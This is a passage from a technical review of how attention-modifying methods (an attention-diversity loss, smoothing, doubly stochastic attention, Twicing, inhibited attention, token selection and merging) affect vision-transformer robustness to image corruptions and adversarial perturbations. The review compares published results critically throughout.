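This is unsurprising given the sizes of the two losses. Going from fully shared to fully diagonal attention lowers ADL by 0.93. With $\lambda = 1$, that reduces the total loss about as much as raising the predicted probability of the correct class from 40% to 100%. With $\lambda = 10$, it reduces the total loss by 9.3, which is more than the classification loss of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 = 6.9). The network can then lower its total loss more by rearranging its attention than by learning to classify.

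The threshold has a narrower optimum:

| τ | Cutoff for 196 tokens | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ADL | – | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 83.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 84.0 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 83.9 | 45.8 |

Raising $\tau$ from 2 to 3 removes almost two-thirds of the benefit. This is odd if ADL works by breaking up strong vertical lines, because a token that receives 10% or more of the attention is far above all four cutoffs. Weights of 1 or 2% may matter more than they appear to in the heat maps, or some of the variation may be due to chance.

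Guo and colleagues label the first row "0 (Baseline)", and its scores match those of the network trained without ADL. They therefore don't appear to have tested ADL without a threshold, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributes.

They chose both settings based on results on ImageNet-C, which probably makes the mCE look slightly better than it would on new corruptions. This objection applies less to the gains on ImageNet-R and ACDC.

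### Noise and blur

Guo and colleagues report that the combined method helps most against noise, where it lowers the average corruption error by 5.3 points across the three kinds. They report smaller reductions of 2.5 points for digital corruptions, 2.0 points for weather and 1.5 points for the four kinds of blur.

The size of this contrast depends heavily on the baseline. *AdaNCA* remeasured the unmodified FAN-B-Hybrid and found the same mCE of 46.1, but the errors were distributed differently across corruptions. For example, the corruption error for Gaussian noise was 36.5, compared with 40.1 in Guo and colleagues' table. The next table averages the errors within each group of corruptions.

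| Corruption group | Baseline, Guo and colleagues | Baseline, *AdaNCA* | ADL | TAP and ADL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38.7 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
| Blur | 54.5 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Weather | 39.5 | 40.1 | 38.4 | 37.5 |
| Digital | 50.2 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |

Against *AdaNCA*'s baseline, the combined method gains 2.4 to 2.8 points in every group, and the larger gain on noise disappears. The two papers may have processed the images differently, so subtracting one paper's errors from the other's is not a fully reliable comparison. Still, the larger gain on noise could come partly from a baseline that happened to do badly on noise.

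The same doubt applies to the evidence that TAP works by averaging out noise. Measured against *AdaNCA*'s baseline, TAP's gain on noise shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.5, and its effect on blur changes from almost nothing to a gain of 1.2 points.

The contrast between noise and blur also appears in segmentation. On Cityscapes-C, the combined method raised average mIoU from 62.1% to 68.2% under the four noise corruptions, but only from 68.2% to 68.7% under the four blurs. ADL alone raised it by 5.7 points under noise and 0.3 points under blur. These results fit the idea that diagonal attention keeps errors independent so that averaging can cancel them, since noise adds independent errors and blur does not.

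On ACDC's real photographs, the combined method raised mIoU by 5.1 points at night, 3.7 in snow and 2.7 in rain, but by only 0.5 in fog. Low-light photographs tend to contain more sensor noise, which may explain part of the gain at night. However, darkness also changes much else in an image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

### Stability without better tracking

Guo and colleagues found that TAP and ADL together made attention maps more stable under noise than ADL alone did. But a partly diagonal map can score well on cosine similarity while the rest of its attention moves, as in the earlier example with 70% self-attention. To test whether ADL also stabilises the exchange between tokens, researchers could delete the diagonal entries, rescale each row to sum to 1, and compare the clean and noisy maps again. The six global heads would be especially informative because they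 carry most of the exchange.

### Adversarial attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Guo and colleagues found that the combined method raised FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy under a five-step version (PGD-5) from 30.5% to 32.2%, while ADL alone raised it to 31.8%.

*AdaNCA* tested the released models independently and found a larger gain for FAN but a loss for RVT:

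| Attack | FAN-B-Hybrid, before and after (%) | RVT-B, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.0 → 18.6 | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| CW | 7.6 → 9.2 | 21.5 → 19.3 |
| APGD-DLR | 10.4 → 13.5 | 21.9 → 17.7 |
| APGD-CE | 13.1 → 16.9 | 31.4 → 26.8 |

The RVT baseline for the last three attacks was trained on a larger dataset, ImageNet-22K, which may exaggerate the losses. The PGD baseline comes from the original RVT paper and does not have this problem, but RVT still loses 2.3 points against PGD.

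Both papers describe a PGD attack with five steps of size 0.5, but they report accuracies of 30.5% and 15.0% for the unmodified FAN-B-Hybrid, so their attacks must differ in some other way. The gain for FAN appears in both sets of tests but doesn't extend to RVT, even though the combined method improves both networks on ordinary corruptions.

*AdaNCA* also proposes an alternative, which inserts two or three small modules between a network's layers. In each module, neighbouring tokens exchange information several times in a row. Without any penalty on attention, these modules lowered RVT-B's mCE to 43.2, compared with 44.7 for TAP and ADL. In FAN-B-Hybrid, TAP and ADL did better, with an mCE of 43.7 compared with 44.7 for the modules.

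### A controlled test of diversity

To test whether making attention rows less similar improves robustness, Ponnock added ADL to the training of the small ViTs that copy a teacher's attention maps. Ponnock computed the loss separately for each head and set $\lambda$ to 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3, with three random seeds for each setting. Before the experiment, Ponnock had predicted that ADL would help.

The penalty made the rows less alike. By Guo and colleagues' formula, row similarity was 0.468 without ADL and fell by 0.0025, 0.0038, 0.0100 and 0.0247 at the four settings. Row entropy hardly changed, which is further evidence that ADL can affect how alike the rows are without making each row more even.

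Robustness did not improve as a result. Ponnock compared networks with similar clean accuracy by the share of that accuracy they kept on four collections of unusual images, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The average changes were −0.3, +0.8, +0.2 and 0.0 percentage points, with no trend as $\lambda$ increased.

The test could have missed a modest benefit, because the 95% intervals around these averages extended at least 2.6 points in either direction, and Guo and colleagues' gains from ADL were only 1.8 points on ImageNet-A and 1.5 on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-C was a secondary test with one network per setting. The network with $\lambda = 1$ kept 71.0% of its clean accuracy and the one with $\lambda = 3$ kept 69.5%, compared with 70.7% for a fully trained network without ADL.

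Ponnock's networks also had to keep copying their teacher, so their attention could not change much. In Guo and colleagues' networks, ADL replaced the vertical lines with a diagonal, a far larger change than a fall in row similarity from 0.468 to 0.443. Ponnock found that attention became very slightly less stable under corruption at the highest setting, whereas Guo and colleagues found a large increase in stability. This suggests the increase comes from the diagonal itself, not from diversity in general.

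Neither study separates the effect of the diagonal pattern from that of the penalty that produces it. One way would be to train FAN-B-Hybrid without ADL, but with two heads in each layer fixed so that every token attends only to itself. If this network were as robust as one trained with ADL, the benefit would come from some heads preserving each token's own content, and the remaining heads could overfocus without doing much harm.

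## Other attention rules that limit or sharpen concentration

ADL acts only during training, as a penalty that training can trade off against accuracy. Changing the rule that turns logits into attention weights can also control concentration, and it applies to every image. If Guo and colleagues are right that spreading attention makes a network more robust, rules that spread it should reduce errors on corrupted images, and rules that concentrate it should increase them.

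### Flattening each row

The simplest change is to divide every logit by a number $T$ greater than 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Gu and colleagues proposed this for vision transformers under the name "smoothed attention":

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/T)}$$

The table shows the effect on the earlier row with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
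|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The effect is much stronger in a long row. If one of 196 tokens has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, a temperature of 2 cuts that token's weight from 0.50 to 0.07.

Raising the temperature does not change the order of token weights within a row, so rows with the same highest-weighted token still share it. Rows with different highest-weighted tokens become more alike because they all move towards uniform attention. If two rows of 196 tokens each put half their weight on a different token, a temperature of 2 raises their cosine similarity from 0.02 to 0.57. Smoothing therefore reduces concentration within rows but can increase similarity between rows, which is the other half of the definition of overfocusing.

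Smoothing makes attention more stable in rows where the leading tokens are nearly tied, but makes strongly concentrated rows easier to disturb. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides any disturbance by $T$, but it moves concentrated rows into the range where softmax responds more strongly. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the sensitivity measure of Yudin and colleagues from 0.04 to 0.11 for two tokens with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and reduces it from 0.50 to 0.25 for weights of 0.52 and 0.48.

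Gu and colleagues designed attention smoothing to defend against adversarial patches, which can draw nearly all of a row's attention. Smoothing limits how much of the patch's content reaches the other tokens. It made DeiT more robust to these patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. It also helped LeViT, a network that combines convolutions with attention, but made little difference to Swin, whose attention windows already limit how far a single patch can reach.

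Their results for natural corruptions come from networks without smoothing, so they don't show whether smoothing helps with noise or blur. Smoothing could do harm when only part of an image is corrupted, because DeiT tended to give naturally corrupted patches less weight and smoothing would restore some of it. If token 4 in the table is a noisy patch, a temperature of 2 triples its share of the output.

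### Giving every token the same total attention

Doubly stochastic attention makes every column of the attention map sum to 1, as well as every row. No token can then receive more than $1/N$ of all the attention in the map, so a vertical line cannot form. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) introduced this rule to transformers, using Sinkhorn's algorithm. The algorithm starts from the exponentials of the logits and alternately divides each column and each row by its total until all the totals are close to 1.

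The invented four-token map from the introduction shows how this works. Its column totals are 2.72, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.29. Dividing the first row's weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 by these totals gives 0.24, 0.46, 0.19 and 0.10. These already sum to 0.99, so the remaining steps make only tiny corrections. The complete map becomes:

| Output token | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
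| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Token 1 originally received between 64% and 72% of the attention from each of the four tokens. It now receives about a quarter from each, and the differences between the rows determine how the remaining attention is distributed. For example, output token 1 now attends most to input 2 because its row originally had a higher weight on input 2 than the other rows did. Mean row entropy rises from 0.67 to 0.94, and row similarity falls from 0.98 to 0.81.

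Sinkhorn's algorithm also removes one of the ways in which corruption can shift attention. The final weights have the form

$$A_{ij} = u_i \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j$$

where the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ take whatever values make the rows and columns sum to 1. If noise changes the key of token $j$ so that its logit rises by $c$ in every row, $v_j$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{c}$ and the map stays exactly the same. Under ordinary softmax, the same change would brighten the whole column. Changes that differ between rows still get through.

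The rule allows both even and concentrated attention, since the uniform map and the diagonal map both satisfy it. A row can still put all its weight on one token as long as the other rows attend to different tokens. However, the rule prevents many tokens from sharing a null sink, whether on a patch or a register. This could reduce accuracy if heads need a way to switch off.

Sander and colleagues also found that the attention maps of ordinary transformers became closer to doubly stochastic during training. An overfocused map is about as far from doubly stochastic as a map can be, so softmax training does not always lead to overfocusing.

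### Fog, noise and doubly stochastic attention

Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, compared five attention rules in small ViTs, tuning each rule's settings separately on clean images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class dataset scaled to the usual 224 by 224 pixels. They first tested Gaussian noise, but the rules barely differed, so they switched to fog. The table gives accuracy in percent.

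| Dataset | Attention rule | Clean | Fog in test images | Fog in training images | Fog in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 88.6 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Doubly stochastic | 88.0 | 67.2 | 81.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 65.0 | 33.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Doubly stochastic | 59.2 | 29.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Imagenette | Softmax | 77.0 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
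| Imagenette | Doubly stochastic | 75.3 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 75.2 |

The test most similar to ImageNet-C, which evaluates networks on corruptions they did not train on, added fog only to the test images. In this test, doubly stochastic attention raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 (20 of its 10,000 test images) and 0.5 points on Imagenette, but lowered it by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100.

The gains were larger when the training images were also foggy, at 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on Imagenette. A network trained on fog can learn to handle it, so this condition mainly tests how well a network using each rule learns from foggy images. On CIFAR-100, softmax remained ahead by 3.5 points.

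Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues nevertheless call doubly stochastic attention the most robust rule, because they judge robustness by the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps. With fog in both the training and test images, it kept 81.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.0% for softmax. But it classified fewer foggy images correctly than softmax did, and it kept a higher share partly because its clean accuracy was 5.8 points lower. With fog only in the test images, softmax kept the higher share on CIFAR-100, 51.5% compared with 49.0%.

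The comparison changes more than the column constraint. Their version of Sinkhorn's algorithm also divides the logits by a temperature-like parameter $\varepsilon$. They used 2 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.2 for Imagenette, so the logits were half as large on CIFAR-10 and five times as large on Imagenette. The small gains under test-time fog appeared on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, so flatter attention alone does not explain them.

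They also stopped the algorithm after at most 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 6 on the other two datasets. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) used 50 steps, after finding that attention maps were effectively doubly stochastic by then. The number of steps needed depends on the logits, and the four-token example needed hardly any, but in the networks limited to six steps, some columns may still have summed to more than 1.

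The weak result for Gaussian noise is the more serious problem for the fourth claim. Guo and colleagues used Gaussian noise to show attention shifting, and doubly stochastic attention prevents any token from dominating the map. If overfocusing caused many of the errors under noise, doubly stochastic attention should have shown a clear advantage. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect one, citing earlier work on Gaussian kernels in which doubly stochastic normalisation handled noise of varying strength across data points better than row normalisation did.

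The result is weaker evidence because the softmax networks are not known to be overfocused. The comparison measures accuracy, not column shares or row similarity, and small networks trained on small datasets may never have developed strong vertical lines in their attention maps.

Sigmoid attention can be used to test whether softmax causes trouble by making tokens compete for a fixed total. It converts each logit independently into a weight between 0 and 1, so a row's total can vary and a head can switch off by making all its weights small. Removing the competition did not make these networks more robust. On foggy test images, sigmoid attention scored 61.5% on CIFAR-10, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 49% on Imagenette, well below softmax each time. It was also less accurate than softmax on clean images, but the gap was larger under fog on all three datasets.

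### Restoring differences between tokens

Twicing attention changes what a head does with its attention map after softmax. Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *Transformer Meets Twicing*, start from the view of attention as a smoothing filter. A head first computes the usual output $AV$, where $V$ is the matrix of value vectors. It then subtracts this from $V$ to find what the smoothing removed, applies the same attention map to the remainder, and adds the result:

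$$AV + A(V - AV) = (2A - A^2)V$$

Suppose there are two tokens whose values are 1 and 0:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad 2A - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.84&0.16\\0.48&0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary attention gives outputs of 0.80 and 0.60, which shrinks the difference between the tokens from 1 to 0.20. Twicing gives 0.84 and 0.48, which leaves a difference of 0.36. More generally, if ordinary attention multiplies a component of the differences by $\lambda$ at each step, Twicing multiplies it by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$, which is larger for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, three steps leave 12.5% of the component with ordinary attention and 42% with Twicing.

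This makes Twicing a remedy for oversmoothing, but it has no effect on a perfectly overfocused map, in which all the rows of $A$ are identical. Each row of $A^2$ is a weighted average of the rows of $A$, so in this case $A^2$ equals $A$ and the rule returns the original map. The closer an attention map is to being perfectly overfocused, the less Twicing changes it.

Abdullaev and Nguyen tested it on ImageNet with a small DeiT of 5.7 million parameters and with a FAN.

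| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| DeiT, Twicing in layers 10 to 12 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| DeiT, Twicing in all layers | 72.6 | 70.3 |
| FAN | 77.1 | 60.7 |
| FAN, Twicing | 77.2 | 60.5 |

Using Twicing in only the last three layers of DeiT, where oversmoothing is worst, lowered the mCE as much as using it in every layer. In a sample of 100 images, the average cosine similarity between tokens rose to just under 0.9 by the last layer of the original network but stayed below 0.75 with Twicing. Twicing increased the number of operations by about 6% when used in all layers and by less than 2% when used in the last three.

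Abdullaev and Nguyen describe DeiT's attention in their heat maps as "collapsed to one or few points", whereas the Twicing network's attention covers more of the object. The rule by itself can't spread attention when the rows are identical, so this difference must have developed during training. Both the broader attention and the greater variety among the tokens may have contributed to the lower mCE.

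Twicing improved FAN by only 0.2 points, which is about as much as the mCE of an identical network varies between tables in Guo and colleagues' paper. They described overfocusing most fully in FAN. If FAN's attention rows were already nearly identical, one would expect a negligible gain, although its channel attention could also have left less for Twicing to improve.

### Subtracting the weakest matches

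The methods so far flatten attention, share it out or restore differences between tokens. Inhibited self-attention, the rule that van der Wal and colleagues proposed, makes attention more selective. It computes the usual softmax weights $A^+$ and a second set, $A^-$, by applying softmax to the negated logits. This second operation is called softmin, and it gives the most weight to the poorest matches. The rule subtracts one set from the other, replaces anything below a tiny positive number with that number, and rescales each row to sum to 1:

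$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \max\left(A^+_{ij} - \alpha A^-_{ij},\; 10^{-10}\right), \qquad A^{\text{inhib}}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sum_k \tilde{A}_{ik}}$$

The network learns the strength $\alpha$, which starts at 1. With that value, the earlier row changes as follows.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Softmax | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
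| Softmin | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Difference | 0.61 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Inhibited attention | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For fixed logits, the rule can make overfocusing worse. In the row where one of 196 tokens has half the weight, each of the other 195 has a softmax weight of 0.0026 and a softmin weight of 0.0051. The subtraction therefore removes all 195, leaving the leading token with essentially all of the row's weight.

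In trained networks, van der Wal and colleagues found the opposite. The logits in the last layer covered a narrower range than in the ordinary ViT, and attention was more evenly balanced over a limited set of tokens, mostly on the object. By their measures, attention was also less concentrated on single tokens. This may be because a network using the rule can ignore irrelevant tokens without the large logits that would let one token dominate. If the logits in the table are halved to 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, for example, inhibited attention still gives weights of 0.76 and 0.24 to the first two tokens and none to the others.

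The measure of selectivity was the share of a network's attention that fell on the object in ImageNet images with pixel-level outlines. When only the strongest attention was counted, this share was more than 25 percentage points higher with inhibition than without it. The ordinary ViT's strongest attention often fell outside the object.

They trained a small ViT and a small DeiT with and without inhibition, and averaged the results over three runs. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 79.0% in the ViT and from 79.9% to 80.1% in DeiT. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 40.4% in the ViT and from 42.2% to 42.9% in DeiT. Networks with inhibition also had the best relative mCE in both families, on ImageNet-C and on a companion benchmark with different corruptions. A network can improve its relative mCE by getting worse on clean images, but clean accuracy did not fall here,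 so the improvement is better evidence of robustness.

The Differential Transformer also subtracts one attention map from another, but it computes the second map from separate queries and keys. In the small ViT, it raised clean accuracy to 79.1% but scored 39.2% on ImageNet-R, slightly below the ordinary ViT. Its logits covered a wide range, like those of the ordinary ViT. Subtraction alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of inhibition.

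These results support one part of the fourth claim, since less reliance on single tokens went with better robustness, as Guo and colleagues would predict. They contradict another part, because the network achieved this by ignoring much of the image rather than by letting more of it contribute.

### Processing fewer tokens

Token selection is more selective because it removes some tokens from the computation. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), which is loosely modelled on human eye movements and adds two modules to each layer of DeiT.

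The foveation module builds the queries, keys and values from three versions of the tokens: the originals and the outputs of two successive convolutions, each covering a wider neighbourhood. The fixation module then selects which tokens go through attention and the feed-forward network. The rest pass unchanged to the next layer, where the module selects again. A term in the training loss, $(\text{share selected} - \beta)^2$ averaged over the layers, keeps the share of selected tokens close to a budget $\beta$.

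Akkaya and colleagues trained their models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on the same classes from ImageNet-C. The table compares a small DeiT to a small FDT that has a 50% budget. It shows percent accuracy at the highest corruption severity, averaged within each group of corruptions.

| Corruption group | DeiT-S | FDT, 50% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Blur | 35.3 | 33.1 |
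| Weather | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Digital | 42.4 | 44.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 37.4 | 39.0 |

FDT was better under all three kinds of noise at every severity. Under defocus blur, it started slightly ahead, at 64.9% compared with 63.5%, but fell behind from the third severity onward and ended at 20.9% compared with 25.9%. The pattern was similar under reduced contrast, where it ended at 14.6% compared with 19.5%. Both corruptions make patches look more alike, which may leave the fixation module with too little information to choose well.

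The overall gain from FDT was also smaller in larger networks. With a 50% budget, average accuracy on corrupted images rose by 2.7 points in the Tiny version, 1.8 in the Small version, and 0.3 in the Base version.

An FDT with a 100% budget has the convolutions but keeps every token, so changing the budget separates the effect of selecting tokens from the effect of the convolutions.

| Network | Share of tokens processed (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Adversarial images (%) |
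|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 100 | 80.9 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| FDT, 20% budget | 29 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| FDT, 30% budget | 37 | 80.0 | 54.5 | 40.1 |
| FDT, 50% budget | 56 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 33.3 |
| FDT, 70% budget | 81 | 83.1 | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| FDT, 100% budget | 100 | 84.5 | 62.9 | 32.5 |

With every token in use, FDT was 6.9 points more accurate than DeiT on corrupted images. Leaving out about half the tokens reduced that lead by 5.1 points. The benefit therefore came from the convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens much as TAP does, and token selection reduced that benefit. Lower accuracy in general explains only part of the loss, because the share of clean accuracy that the network kept under corruption also fell, from 74% with a 100% budget to 71% with a 50% budget and 64% with a 20% budget.

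Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. Accuracy was highest with the smallest budget and fell by 13.4 points as the budget rose to 100%. An attacker's changes can do less if the network ignores most of the patches, whereas ordinary noise damages every patch, including the selected ones.

### Merging tokens

SATA, the token-merging method of Nikzad and colleagues, has the largest reported gains from changing which tokens a vision transformer processes. In the last few layers of a trained network, SATA scores each token by how closely its average value agrees with those of the tokens it attends to. Tokens with intermediate scores go through the feed-forward network as usual. Among those with extreme scores, SATA merges similar pairs before the feed-forward network and lets the rest skip it.

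This cut DeiT-B's mCE from 48.5 to 28.7 without training, about ten times the improvement from TAP and ADL together. In a standard ViT-B, the method reached an mCE of 13.6 and a clean accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 88.4% for DINOv3, which has about 80 times as many parameters. The 2025 conference version by Nikzad and colleagues reports the same ViT-B figures.

The code in the paper's appendix may contain an error. It gathers the selected tokens from all the images in a batch into one list, then cuts the list into equal parts, one for each image. If some images contribute more tokens than others, some of one image's tokens end up in another image's sequence. Researchers often process ImageNet's validation images in class order, so neighbouring images in a batch would usually show the same class, and the leaked tokens would help the model identify it.

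The printed code includes comments about making the numbers equal but not the instructions to do it, so the full program may avoid the problem. Running the method on one image at a time would show whether it does. Until someone runs that test, the SATA results are not usable evidence about robustness.

### How many tokens, or which ones?

On clean images, a network can work without many of its tokens if the right ones are removed. *SPOT* (Schlesinger, Farzam and colleagues, 2025) trained small predictors to remove tokens as they pass through the layers of DeiT and a related network. This cut computation by up to 40% with little or no loss of accuracy.

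Their predictors combine each token's own features with the mean and variance of the attention it gives and receives, in the current layer and all earlier ones, because high attention in a single map often falls on patches without meaningful content. This makes them less likely to remove a token too early when it briefly receives little attention. This could matter more on corrupted images, where attention is less stable.

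The FDT results suggest that tokens a network can do without on a clean image become useful when the image is corrupted. One possible explanation is that the extra tokens add little information about a clean image but help to average out noise. Averaging 98 tokens reduces independent errors to about 1/10 of their original size, while averaging all 196 reduces them to 1/14.

A budget limits how many tokens can take part but not how a row divides its attention among them, so even the FDT with a 100% budget could put most of its weight on a few. Doubly stochastic attention controls that division more directly by requiring every token to receive the same total. It brought almost no benefit when only the test images were foggy, so making all tokens contribute equally is evidently not enough.

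Inhibited self-attention is the better test of whether the choice of tokens matters, because every token remains available and the training is otherwise the same. Its networks lost less accuracy under corruption and directed more attention to the object. Which tokens receive attention therefore seems to matter more than how evenly it is spread, but the two effects are hard to separate because these networks also relied less on single tokens. Comparing FDT's selected tokens with an equal number of randomly chosen ones would isolate the effect of the choice.
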